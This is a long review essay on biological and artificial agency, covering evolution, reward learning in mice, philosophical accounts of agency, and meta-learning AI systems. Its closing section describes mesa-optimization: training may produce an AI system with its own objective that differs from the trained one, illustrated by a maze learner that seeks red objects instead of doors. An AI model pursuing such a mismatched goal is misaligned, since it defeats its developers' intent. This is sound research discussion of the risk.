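
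The lineage responds to consequences, a part of the test that many other changing things fail. If the choice of spout stopped affecting reproduction, selection on that choice would stop too. A dammed river also takes a new course, but the water only follows the slope in front of it and would do so whether or not that course reached the sea. However, Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method identifies agents correctly assumes, among other things, that agents choose the best available policy. The aggressive birds show that a population can adapt in a way that leaves all its members worse off.

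The learning rule stays the same in every row of the table, at least during one mouse's life. Its learning rate may change, but then the procedure that adjusts it stays the same. A rule only changes synapses, so the fairest test is to alter the effects of those changes. Suppose an experimenter rewires the mouse so that strengthening a synapse makes the corresponding lick less likely. A simple dopamine-based rule alone fails this test, like the thermostat with the converted heater. It would keep strengthening the synapses that were active before the water came, so the mouse would lick the good spout less and less.

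The rule together with the synapses it changes does better. If water starts moving after every drink, this combined system comes to produce different behaviour, and it does so because of the water. Kenton and colleagues' analysis of actor-critic learning shows why the pieces have to go together. In this arrangement, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, whose score depends only on how well it predicts the reward:

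critic's score = −(reward − prediction)²

The critic can score perfectly even if no reward ever comes, so if we treat it as the only agent, we wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to get reward. Describing the actor and critic as a single unit gives us one agent whose goal is reward.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on which variables we include. The first row of the table has this problem. A mouse that always leaves a spout after three dry licks will change spouts without changing that habit. Its policy has changed if we treat each lick as a separate decision, but not if the policy covers the whole session.

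The combined system of the rule and its synapses also may not be a new agent. Kenton and colleagues' method groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it mistakenly counts a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent. If the combined system and the mouse both adapt to get water, the method gives us no grounds for counting them as two agents.

### No goal in mind, no foresight, no one who benefits

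The causal definition leaves out an inner representation of the goal, which many philosophers think agency requires. Okasha considers this the most promising candidate for what all goal-directed processes have in common. It explains how a salmon can swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, because the representation still exists. Evolution has no such representation. The learning rule comes closer, since V represents expected reward. But a system with a goal compares the goal with the world and tries to change the world to match, whereas the update rule changes V to match what the spout delivers.

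If agency requires representing a goal, some animals are not agents either. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist might explain that they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead, but Okasha thinks that a bee "does not really want anything" and is only responding to its hormones. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey as if they had planned the route, but experiments show that they steer by horizontal lines in their field of vision. Anyone who still counts the bee as an agent needs another reason to exclude the lineage. One possible reason, which organism-centred accounts emphasize, is that a bee has a body to keep alive.

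Evolution also lacks foresight. A chess player can give up a queen to win three moves later, but selection can't favor a harmful mutation because it will be useful later. If two mutations together would double an animal's offspring but the first alone halves them, the first will usually disappear before the second arises, unless learning makes up for the harm, as it can in the Baldwin effect. Kouvaris and colleagues' work partly answers this objection, because a lineage that has stored past regularities can be ready for conditions it has never met, provided they resemble the old ones. A mouse that chooses by stored values has the same limit. Evolution's lack of foresight shows that it doesn't plan, but this rules out agency only if we also exclude every animal that acts from habit.

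The objection that nobody's interests are at stake is harder to answer. When the aggressive birds take over, selection has worked as it always does, yet every bird is worse off than its peaceful ancestors were. The same objection applies to the learning rule. Much the same rule operates in every mouse, including two mice competing for one spout, and it gains nothing when either of them drinks. A defender can point out that there is also conflict within the fly with the sperm-killing chromosome. But organisms have evolved ways to suppress internal conflict, and nothing comparable suppresses the conflict between owls and mice. A rule operating in one mouse's synapses avoids the problem only because the mouse is then the single animal that benefits.

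### What the word "agent" would add

To call the learning rule an agent, we would have to count the synapses it changes as part of the rule and accept that a system can be an agent without representing a goal. We would also have to accept that whether the system is an agent may depend on which variables we use to describe it. None of this is absurd, and someone who wants a broad notion of agency may accept all three conditions.

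Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes two requirements for a scientifically respectable concept of agency. Agency must be among the causes of what happens, and explanations must need it. The rule and its synapses meet the first requirement, since together they change the mouse's behaviour, but they have more trouble with the second. If we describe the rule as a mechanism that selection favoured because it helped the mouse's ancestors find water, we can explain why the mouse learns which spout is good, and predict that rewiring its synapses would make it avoid that spout. If we instead describe the rule as an agent seeking water, we might expect it to notice the rewiring and correct it, which it cannot do.

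*Biological agency* argues that organisms, too, are better explained by evolved feedback mechanisms than by agency. That claim is too strong for at least some animals. Rats that have learned to press a lever for a food press it less once they have come to dislike the food, even if they haven't earned it by pressing since. We can predict this change from what the rats want and what they know about the lever, and any description of the mechanism would have to include much the same information. The learning rule has no wants or knowledge apart from the rat's, so calling it an agent doesn't help us predict anything more.

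## Whether the organism, its subsystems or nothing is the agent

If neither evolution nor the learning rule is a convincing agent, the obvious alternative is the mouse. Philosophers disagree about what would make a mouse an agent, and some doubt that it is one. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have tended to model agency on deliberate human action, which makes its simpler forms hard to explain. Three other accounts start from simpler cases, namely conditioned rats, bacteria and programs that learn from reward.

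### Dretske on how learning makes reasons

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show how an animal's reasons can explain its movements when its neurons already seem to explain them. His answer depends on the difference between triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a thermostat wired to a garage door. When the room warms up, a metal strip bends, a circuit closes and the door opens. The warmth is the triggering cause. The structuring cause explains why the thermostat opens the garage instead of switching on the furnace, such as the owner's discovery that opening the door cools the house. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer mouse. Moving it triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the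 programming are the structuring causes.

Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. From the start, the light produces some state in the rat's brain, but at first this state does not cause pressing. It gradually comes to do so because it occurs when the light is on, which is when pressing brings food. Dretske concludes that the state now represents the light and is a simple belief. The rat presses partly because of what the state means, since the state came to cause pressing because of its connection with the light.

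Inherited behaviour does not qualify. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses Dretske's example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but the plant did not learn this response. In Dretske's view, natural selection explains why there are plants like this, while the plant's genes explain why this one changes colour. The philosopher Elliott Sober compares this to a teacher who admits only children who can read. Her rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can.

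Butlin reports an objection from Dennett, who asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. The Baldwin effect makes this question more pressing. Suppose some animals learn to avoid a bitter berry, and many generations later their descendants avoid it from birth. Dretske has to say that the ancestors avoided the berry for a reason and the descendants do not, even though they behave the same way. A defender could answer that the ancestors would have eaten the berry if it had tasted good. That may be true, but it is a fact about the ancestors' flexibility, and an animal can be flexible without having learned to be.

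Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, attacks the reliance on history more directly, arguing that we would still explain someone's behaviour by her reasons even if we were convinced that she had existed for only five minutes. Butlin, whose account also requires a history, accepts that a perfect copy of an adult that formed by chance would not be an agent at first. Most people will probably find Ludwig's verdict more natural.

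Ludwig also points out that the same belief can have different effects. The belief that someone has insulted me may lead me to hit him, plot against him or do nothing. Likewise, a mouse that expects water on the right will lick there if it is thirsty and stay put if it is not. Ludwig doubted that simple reinforcement could prepare an inner state for such a flexible role. Wang and colleagues' results weaken this doubt. On the task with 32 locations, training by reward produced activity in their networks that led to different moves depending on where the rewards lay.

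### Learning while the synapses stay fixed

The learned learner is a harder case for Dretske. In a trained mouse, blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex has no detectable effect on learning from trial to trial. Suppose, then, that no synapse changes when the mouse gives up on the left spout. Dretske did not discuss such a case, so we have to argue for an answer from his conditions and cannot attribute it to him.

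We could treat the running tally of rewards as the inner state. Over weeks of training, a pattern of activity gained control over licking right because it correlated with water on the right. A few dry licks on the left now trigger that pattern, which triggers the new choice. On this view, the mouse acts for a reason, but the slow learning gave that reason its meaning, and the fast learning only changes which belief the mouse currently has.

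One can also start from the tone that opens each choice. Before the odds changed, the tone led to a left lick, and a dozen trials later the same tone led to a right lick. The recent outcomes explain the difference, so they are the structuring cause, even though neural activity holds their trace. Ludwig notes that one can identify a structuring cause only relative to a type of effect and a background condition. Both descriptions of the mouse can therefore be correct.

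The two descriptions conflict over an animal whose genes have built the whole tallying circuit. On the first, its choices are as inherited as the gilia's colours, while on the second, it has learned where the water is and acts for a reason. The second fits Dretske's aim better, because he wanted an individual's experience to explain what it does, and his conditions do not mention synapses. But the second also covers a heater that runs harder because the room has stayed cold for an hour, since the heater's recent past changes how it responds to the same temperature. Anyone who wants to exclude the heater needs a further condition.

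### Keeping oneself going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, would exclude the heater because it does not maintain itself. They set three conditions for an agent:

- It must define its own boundary with its surroundings. A gas in a container fails, because only the container holds it together.
- It must be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten fails while its mother warms it, even though the warmth is good for it.
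- Its activity must follow norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person, but they do not serve any norm of hers.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. The second is the hardest to define, because agents often let outside forces do the work, as a gliding bird does. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the interaction with two equations:

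dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. Each affects the other, so the equations are symmetrical. Both also depend on background conditions, and an agent repeatedly changes some of these, written p, in a way that the environment typically does not:

Δp = H(S)

For example, a diver on a cliff uses her muscles to end her contact with the ground, and gravity then pulls her down. A mouse that moves its tongue from one spout to the other also changes p, because it changes which spout can wet its tongue.

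The boundary and the norms both come from the way the system is organized. Each of its processes depends on another, supports another, and would run down if isolated. Whatever keeps the system going is good for it, so water is good for the mouse regardless of what the experimenter thinks. The artificial networks on the two-spout task differ because a programmer chose their reward and they do not break down when they fail to get it.

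On this account, the mouse was an agent before it learned anything. Learning, and learning to learn, increase the range of problems it can cope with. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a similar progression from protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

Behaviour that does nothing for an animal's survival is awkward for this account. A plover that pretends to have a broken wing risks its life for its chicks. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that an action only has to help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent, and that these may include habits or social processes as well as metabolism. But they would have to identify the process that the plover's display maintains. If any lasting pattern counts as such a process, the condition excludes very little.

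### Actions that make later rewards possible

Butlin keeps Dretske's requirement of learning but thinks it is too weak. A program that learns to label photographs of pandas meets Dretske's conditions, because an internal pattern that correlates with pandas comes to control the label. Butlin doubts that such a program has a goal, because its labels do not affect which photograph comes next, and its training could not have used such effects even if they existed.

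Butlin therefore requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the learner comes to do things because of what they make possible later. The term γV(next) in the prediction error is one way to achieve this, since it passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led to it. Planning with a learned model is another.

The mouse with two spouts may not meet this condition. Butlin thinks that systems for solving bandit problems, such as a choice between levers, are generally not agents, because the choices don't change the situation. Hattori and colleagues' task is not quite a bandit problem, since an unvisited spout becomes more likely to hold water. But their mice showed no sign of using this fact, while the artificial networks did. On this task alone, the networks have the better claim to agency. The mice in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' two-step task have a stronger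 claim than Hattori and colleagues' mice, because they chose a side according to which port it usually led to. Mice can evidently learn for the sake of later steps, even if the two-spout task gives them little chance to show this.

Meta-reinforcement learning complicates Butlin's verdict on bandits, although he does not discuss it. Suppose that one lever pays on half of its pulls, while another has a 40 percent chance of being a lever that always pays and otherwise never pays. For a single pull, the first lever is better, at 0.5 against 0.4. With ten pulls to come, it is better to try the second lever and return to the first if it fails:

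0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.7

Staying with the first lever yields only 5 on average. The first pull of the second lever is worthwhile because of the information it provides. Wang and colleagues' outer loop gives early pulls credit for later rewards, so it can teach a network to explore for information. The pulls would then have instrumental value, even though they don't change the levers.

Butlin holds that an output is an action if the right kind of learning produced it, so a system that can no longer learn can still be an agent. Freezing the network's connections therefore would not change whether it counts as one. By the same reasoning, a trained mouse is still an agent when an experimenter blocks its plasticity.

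### Parts that disagree

Butlin attributes goals to whole systems because they are what interacts with the world over time. But some parts of a system have their own values and learning. Each of the four networks in Dulberg and colleagues' simulated creature had its own reward and learned which moves led to it. In an animal, habit and planning can favor different actions, as when an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. If the parts learn separately and conflict, one might count several agents in one organism.

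The usual reply is that the parts share a body. Hunger and thirst cannot send a mouse left and right at once, and the mouse dies if either need goes unmet for long enough. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent drives itself as a whole, so a movement produced by an isolated module is not fully the agent's own. They also deny that a central controller inside the agent could do the regulating if it followed a fixed norm and ignored the state of the rest of the agent. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) also connect agency with control, but they look for agency in hierarchical structures.

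A shared body is not enough for unity, however. A learner driver and an instructor with a second set of pedals produce a single path through traffic and may die in the same crash, but they are still two agents. Orderly behaviour is not enough either. *Content, intention, and explanation* describes how a coherent sequence can arise by chaining, where the organism's structure happens to fit that of its surroundings. Each step might leave the animal facing the cue for the next.

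We can see what is missing by giving a creature like Dulberg and colleagues' a choice between two one-way doors. Food worth 1 is behind the left door and water worth 1 is behind the right, and taking either door means losing the other reward for good. The creature can also wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, the food and water networks both value waiting at 0.9, but the food network's value is based on going left on the next step and the water network's on going right.

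| Move | Food network | Water network | Total | One network rewarded for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right door | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If the creature always makes the move with the highest total value, it waits forever and gets neither food nor water. It has one body and can make only one move at a time, but each network's values depend on a future that the other network will prevent. A single network rewarded for both food and water would go through a door immediately. Occasional random moves would eventually take the divided creature through a door, but only by accident.

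Unity therefore depends partly on whether each part's values reflect what the whole animal will do. An experimenter could test this in mice that are both hungry and thirsty. A mouse with one set of values might hesitate between equally good doors, but it should stop hesitating when one reward gets slightly better. With water worth 1.2, the divided creature would still wait, because waiting would have a total value of 1.98. If a mouse moved promptly, we would have little reason to count its hunger and thirst as separate agents, even if different neurons were responsible for them.

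### Skinner's history instead of an agent

Perhaps nothing in the mouse is an agent. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), B. F. Skinner described three kinds of selection, acting on species, on the behaviour of individuals and on cultures. In each case, he argued, past consequences explain what people used to attribute to an initiating agent. The mouse licks the right spout because similar licks brought water, much as its species has teeth because teeth helped its ancestors to eat. On this view, the history of consequences explains the lick, and no agent is needed to start it.

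An animal's history of rewards cannot fully explain its behavior. When Hattori and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, past rewards largely stopped guiding the mice's choices, although the rewards had been the same. Skinner could accept this, because a history has to affect behavior through the body, and physiologists can study how. Outcome devaluation, where a rat presses a lever less for a food that it now associates with illness, is more of a problem for him. A follower of Skinner can count the illness as part of the rat's history, but to explain why it affects pressing, he has to mention what the rat learned about the lever, which is close to saying that the rat knows what the lever does.

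An agent doesn't have to be a first cause, so the mouse can be an agent even though Skinner is right that it does not start its behaviour from nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the world. For Dretske, a history of reinforcement is what gives an animal reasons, so finding that history does not show that the reasons are missing.

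### Agency as a useful pattern

Dennett's view is milder than Skinner's. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act rationally on them. We can instead predict its behaviour from its physical make-up, or from what someone designed it to do. If an experimenter moves the good spout behind a barrier, we can predict that a thirsty mouse will go round the barrier, even if we know nothing about its neurons. For Dennett, the pattern in the mouse's behaviour is there for anyone to use, and we are justified in treating the mouse as an agent because doing so lets us make such predictions. He thinks there is no further fact about whether it is really an agent.

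The stance allows for agents at several levels. We can treat a person's evening and morning selves as two bargaining agents if that makes her behavior easier to predict, and still treat her as one agent when she buys a house.

Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks this is instructive but flawed, because a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does in pursuit of its supposed goal. If we know that the strip bends and closes a circuit, we gain nothing by adding that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. A mouse, however, can get water by licking, poking a port or waiting. These behaviours have no simple mechanism in common, but they all lead to water, and we miss this if we describe each mechanism separately. Dennett can accept most of this as an account of when the stance is useful.

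Barandiaran and colleagues raise a more ambitious objection. They argue that if a system needs an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, the observer must also be an agent, which something else must mark off in turn, and so on without end. They direct this at accounts that take an agent's boundaries for granted, but it would also count against the view that agency exists only when someone takes a stance. Dennett can avoid the regress by saying that the pattern would support predictions whether or not anyone made them, but this makes his view a modest kind of realism.

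Desmond and Huneman's *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* separates the question of whether explanations that appeal to agency describe something real from the question of whether other explanations could replace them. For example, physicists can explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, but the temperature is still real. Likewise, even a complete account of a mouse's neurons would not prove that its agency was a fiction.

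### The same mouse under different accounts

The accounts differ most clearly when we apply them to particular pieces of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Dretske | Barandiaran and colleagues | Butlin | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn mouse crawls towards warmth without having learned to | Not an action | Action | Not an action | Depends on whether beliefs and desires improve prediction |
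| A trained mouse changes spouts while its synapses stay fixed | Action, on either description | Action | Action, if its training took account of later rewards | Action |
| An overtrained mouse presses for food it would refuse | Action | Doubtful, if an isolated habit drives it | Action | A poor fit, since a rational mouse would stop |

Evidence could change some of these entries. If newborn mice learn within hours which movements bring warmth, Dretske and Butlin could count their crawling as action. Breeders and experimenters can also test whether a mouse takes later rewards into account, and whether its needs have separate values. To test the intentional stance, one team could predict what mice will do in new situations from the animals' wants and beliefs, and another from a model of stored habits. In devaluation experiments, which are a small version of this test, the first team would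 do better with moderately trained rats and often do worse with overtrained ones.

No experiment of this kind can settle whether agency requires learning. Dretske could agree with Barandiaran and colleagues on every fact about the newborn mouse and still give a different answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency has to be relative to a frame of reference. Agency can still be real if they are right, just as a boat's speed is real even though it depends on whether we measure it against the water or the bank. But two people who give different answers because they use different frames may not be disagreeing.

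*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stronger realist view, that agency is a genuine kind with one essential property, the ability to model what would result from different actions. If that property explained why agents also learn from consequences and keep themselves alive, we would have a good reason to define agency by it, just as chemists had a good reason to define gold by its atomic structure. So far, organisms seem able to have some of these properties without the others. Bacteria keep themselves alive without any obvious model of alternatives, and an overtrained rat has learned from consequences but presses the lever as if it had no model of them.

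## AI systems that learn how to learn

An engineer can freeze every connection in an artificial network and check whether it still learns, which nobody can do with a whole mouse. Artificial learned learners are therefore easier to take apart than natural ones. They come about in several ways, which differ in what training changes and what can still change once the system is in use:

| System | What training changes | What changes during use | Nearest biological layer |
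|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on many tasks | Connection strengths (weights) | Activity | Plasticity that builds activity-based learning |
| Language model with examples in its input | Weights | Activity | Activity, with memory for particular events |
| Machine-discovered update rule | The rule | The weights of each agent that uses the rule | Evolution that builds plasticity |
| Model that keeps learning during use | Weights, and sometimes a way of updating them | Some weights, or a stored memory | Plasticity at several speeds, or culture |

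### Agents trained on many tasks

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used much the same design as Wang and colleagues' model of the prefrontal cortex, and let the network make several attempts at each task. The network's activity carried over from one attempt to the next, and they trained it to maximise total reward across all attempts, so it could gain by exploring early on and later using what it found.

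On problems with five levers and ten pulls, the trained network averaged 6.7 rewards. Random choice earned 5.0, and the Gittins index, a standard method that people worked out mathematically, earned 6.6. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 439 and the Gittins index 464. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's performance. This kind of network could therefore carry out a better inner procedure than the one training by reward had found.

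*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, a much larger agent trained in a simulated world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. AdA sees this world in the first person and may have to discover hidden rules, for example that a yellow sphere and a black cube turn into different objects when they come close together. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. On tasks it had not seen in training, AdA improved within minutes with its weights fixed, about as quickly as trained human players.

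A plain recurrent network could not adapt to these tasks. AdA uses a transformer, which can access individual earlier inputs through attention. A recurrent network keeps only a running summary of them. The team also selected training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at its current level of ability. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that AdA benefited from a longer memory, a larger network and a larger pool of tasks, particularly when all three increased together.

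AdA's developers measured its improvement while its weights were fixed, but they inferred that its exploration was "hypothesis-driven". An agent that combines one pair of objects after another might be testing hypotheses about the hidden rule, or it might have learned a habit of trying new pairs. A better test would show the agent evidence that rules out several untried pairs at once. An agent testing hypotheses should then skip all of those pairs, while one with only the habit should still try them.

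Some newer systems don't use reward in the outer process. *Vintix II* (2026) describes two such approaches. In one, a transformer learns to imitate records of other learners improving at their tasks, so it learns how to improve as well as the finished skill. In the other, it is given some experience of a task and learns to predict the best action. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) uses an approach similar to the second across thousands of environments, with a strong policy for each task supplying the actions to predict. In *From Memories to Maps*, a transformer trained in the second way could use a record of exploration to act in new tasks with sensory observations it had never encountered.

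The nearest biological match is the mouse's orbitofrontal cortex, where slow plasticity seems to build a faster way of using past rewards. The main difference is how much training the slow process needs. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes that deep learning usually takes implausible amounts of data to model natural behaviour. An already trained teacher guided AdA for its first four billion steps, whereas Hattori and colleagues' mice needed a few weeks of training. But the mice, like Harlow's monkeys, had a head start from evolution.

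### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A language model is a network, now usually a transformer, that learns to predict the next piece of a text. If its input contains a few worked examples of a new task, it can often do the task without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the transformer's activity carries out something like gradient descent, the standard method of training a network, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

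*Context Collapse* (2026) credits Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) with showing that transformers trained on regression problems approximate gradient descent. In the simplest such problem, the input contains pairs of numbers x and y that follow the rule y = wx, and the network has to predict y for a new x without being told w. If a learner starts with w = 0 and takes one step of size η to reduce the squared error, it gets:

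w = η × sum of (xᵢyᵢ)

prediction = η × sum of yᵢ(xᵢ × new x)

A simple attention layer can compute the second line directly. It compares the new x with each earlier one and adds up the earlier values of y, weighted by those comparisons. Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.1. Then w becomes 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The right answer is 6. A second layer can take another step, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

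*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence against this kind of explanation from Hill and colleagues, who trained transformers on least-squares regression (finding the w with the smallest total squared error). The networks failed when the examples came from a different distribution than in training, although a real least-squares procedure would still have worked. Their behaviour also followed statistical features of the training data, which suggests memorization.

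This is stronger evidence against least squares than against gradient descent. If every number in the example above were ten times larger, the correct w would still be 2, but a single step of the same size would give 0.1 × (200 + 800) = 100. So a network whose gradient steps are sized for its training data would also fail on unfamiliar data. Hill and colleagues' result still shows that the inner procedure can be much less general than its name implies.

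Showing that a transformer could run a learning algorithm is also easier than showing that training produces one. *One for All* (2026) demonstrates temporal-difference learning inside a transformer, but it sets the attention weights by a mathematical construction and leaves training to find little more than a number that acts as the learning rate. And a network trained only on regression may work quite differently from a language model trained on text.

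### Rewards in the prompt

Language models can also improve when their input contains their own earlier attempts, each with a score. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Is Enough* with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using a game in which the player makes 24 from four numbers by arithmetic. The model had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each attempt, the same model, given a different prompt, rated how likely each step was to lead to 24. Each new prompt included the earlier attempts and their ratings. The prompts alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer in light of the highest-rated attempts.

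GPT-4.1 solved 90 percent of the problems at least once this way, compared with 49 percent when it made the attempts independently. It did worse when Song and colleagues removed the reward information or kept only the last three attempts. In another experiment, a model tried to write the abstracts of papers that appeared after its training, and its score kept rising over 200 rounds while other methods levelled off. This second experiment is better evidence for learning from reward, because the model could not have remembered those abstracts.

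Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning takes place inside the model. They call their argument a "duck test" because the model's behaviour looks like reinforcement learning in several ways. But a model could also improve by reworking its earlier attempts while making little use of their scores. Giving the model false scores is one way to test this.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small model, past attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks, along with their scores. When they flipped the scores so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, the model still did much better than it did without any memory of past attempts. On the programming problems, it did only slightly worse than with true scores. Replacing the scores with random ones, or removing them, made almost no difference.

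They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts and changed only the scores. True scores improved on having no memory in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, but they also beat both random and flipped scores in only 14 of those 147. This count may understate the effect of reward, because it excludes ties. If a model solves a problem perfectly whatever scores it is given, we can't tell from that problem whether the model would have used them.

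Another experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated an earlier program. Its program matched an earlier attempt 16 percent of the time when it had seen none of them, and 34 percent when it had seen them without scores. True scores made it repeat the best attempt slightly more often, in 3.0 percent of samples instead of 1.8, and the worst attempt slightly less often. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt increased repeats of it far more, to 13.2 percent. The model therefore resembles Collins's outcome-blind habit, which strengthens whatever a person has just done, although reward also has a small effect.

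The two papers do not flatly contradict each other. They used different models, only the simulated science tasks appeared in both, and Kwon and colleagues did not test any model with more than 100 billion parameters. Song and colleagues also found that 29 percent of the attention components they examined in another model responded differently to high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This shows that the scores affect the model's internal activity, which Kwon and colleagues accept, but not how much they affect what the model does next. Song and colleagues could measure that effect by repeating their experiments with flipped scores.

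The flipped scores also bear on whether the model has reward as an inner goal. A model that pursued the score in its prompt should have imitated the attempts with the highest scores, and so written worse programs when the scores were flipped. Qwen-3.5-9B's programs were hardly worse, so its improvement, though real, is poor evidence that the model wants reward.

In-context learning is closest to activity-based learning in animals. Like the fast learning of Lee and colleagues' expert mice, it is short-lived, because the model loses it when the input is cleared. But a mouse probably keeps only a compact tally of its recent licks, while the model has access to every word of its earlier attempts. *From Memories to Maps* therefore compares a transformer's context to episodic memory, the memory for particular events.

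### Update rules that machines discover

In all these systems, people wrote the learning rule for the outer process. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a program searched for a learning rule instead. A population of agents learned to play 57 Atari video games, and the program adjusted their shared rule so that they would earn more reward. The rule determined how each agent changed its choices and predictions, but the researchers did not specify what the agents should predict.

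The resulting rule outperformed existing rules on the Atari games. It also beat several strong human-designed rules on benchmarks that were not used in the search, which is better evidence that it works well in general. The agents' predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how varied the agents' own future choices would be, something a designer thinking only about expected reward would not have included.

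*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to search for such a rule. Most of the experiments started with a small network that served as part of the learning rule. The program made random variants of the network, trained agents with each, and shifted the network towards the variants whose agents did best. Goldie and colleagues also tried training a second network to copy the first, turning the network into a readable formula, and asking a language model to propose rules as computer code.

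| Method | Extra training runs in the environment | How readable the rule is | How well it copes with many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving a network | Many | Bad | Best |
| Copying it into another network | None | Bad | Good |
| Turning it into a formula | None | Medium | Bad |
| Asking a language model | Few | Good | Medium |

The language model needed only tens of candidates, whereas an earlier search for a formula evaluated 30,000. When a rule had only a few familiar inputs, the model's proposals often worked best in new environments, but many produced errors when the rule had a long list of unusual inputs. In one experiment, its best rule transferred well but was very similar to Adam, the human-designed rule the search started from. The model's rules also benefited from learning rates that Goldie and colleagues had tuned for each test environment. They ran each search only once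 because of the expense, so repeating the searches could change the ranking.

The nearest biological parallel to searching for a learning rule is the evolution of plasticity, because in both cases the rule outlasts the agents that learn with it. However, programmers gave these searches a reward, such as the score in a game, while evolution also had to produce the rewards themselves, such as the taste of sugar. When a language model proposes the rule, culture is a closer parallel than evolution, because the model starts from ideas that people have published.

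### Models that keep changing during use

Freezing the weights is a good way to separate the inner process from the outer one only if the inner process doesn't need to change them. In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights to suit a problem before answering it. Nested learning, which researchers at Google proposed in 2025, treats a network as several learning processes that update at different rates.

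*METTA* (2026) divides fast adaptation similarly. One process adapts within a single attempt at a task, and a neural memory gathers evidence across attempts. The paper reports faster adaptation in simulated movement, object handling and navigation. The benefit extended to families of tasks that the agent had not seen in training, which is a harder test than new examples from a familiar family.

These designs resemble Hattori and colleagues' suggestion that plasticity runs at different speeds in different parts of the brain. The main difference is that engineers can restore a model's original weights after each problem, as they do in many forms of test-time training, while a mouse has to learn about the next spout with synapses already changed by learning about the last one.

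A model can also change what it remembers without changing its weights. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes language models that edit their own input as they work, so they must learn what to keep and discard. They can learn this through reinforcement learning, which stores the strategy in their weights, or from written instructions. The model or a stronger one can revise those instructions based on how well they worked. Choosing the reward is difficult because a model rewarded for removing text may delete information it still needs.

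Written instructions of this kind are the closest to culture because they can pass a way of managing memory from one model to another, much as a teacher's notes might show someone how to keep a written tally of results from each spout. But a person who practises can eventually keep the tally without the notes, whereas a model with fixed weights loses the strategy as soon as someone removes the instructions.

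## What the brain does and does not show about AI

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people now choose to have no children. Some writers on AI safety argue that training an AI system might likewise produce a system that wants something other than what it was trained for. Critics reply that evolution is the wrong comparison, and that learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI training.

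### Evolution as a warning

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for this comparison. The paper calls the outer process a base optimizer and any optimizer it produces a mesa-optimizer, which may have an objective of its own. An optimizer, in this sense, searches through options, such as possible plans, for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A learned learner that only stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss is not an optimizer either, for the same reason.

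Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a mismatch of objectives with a maze where the learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so a learner that seeks doors and a learner that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second learner still navigates competently, but it goes to a red object instead of a door.

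In the biological version, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

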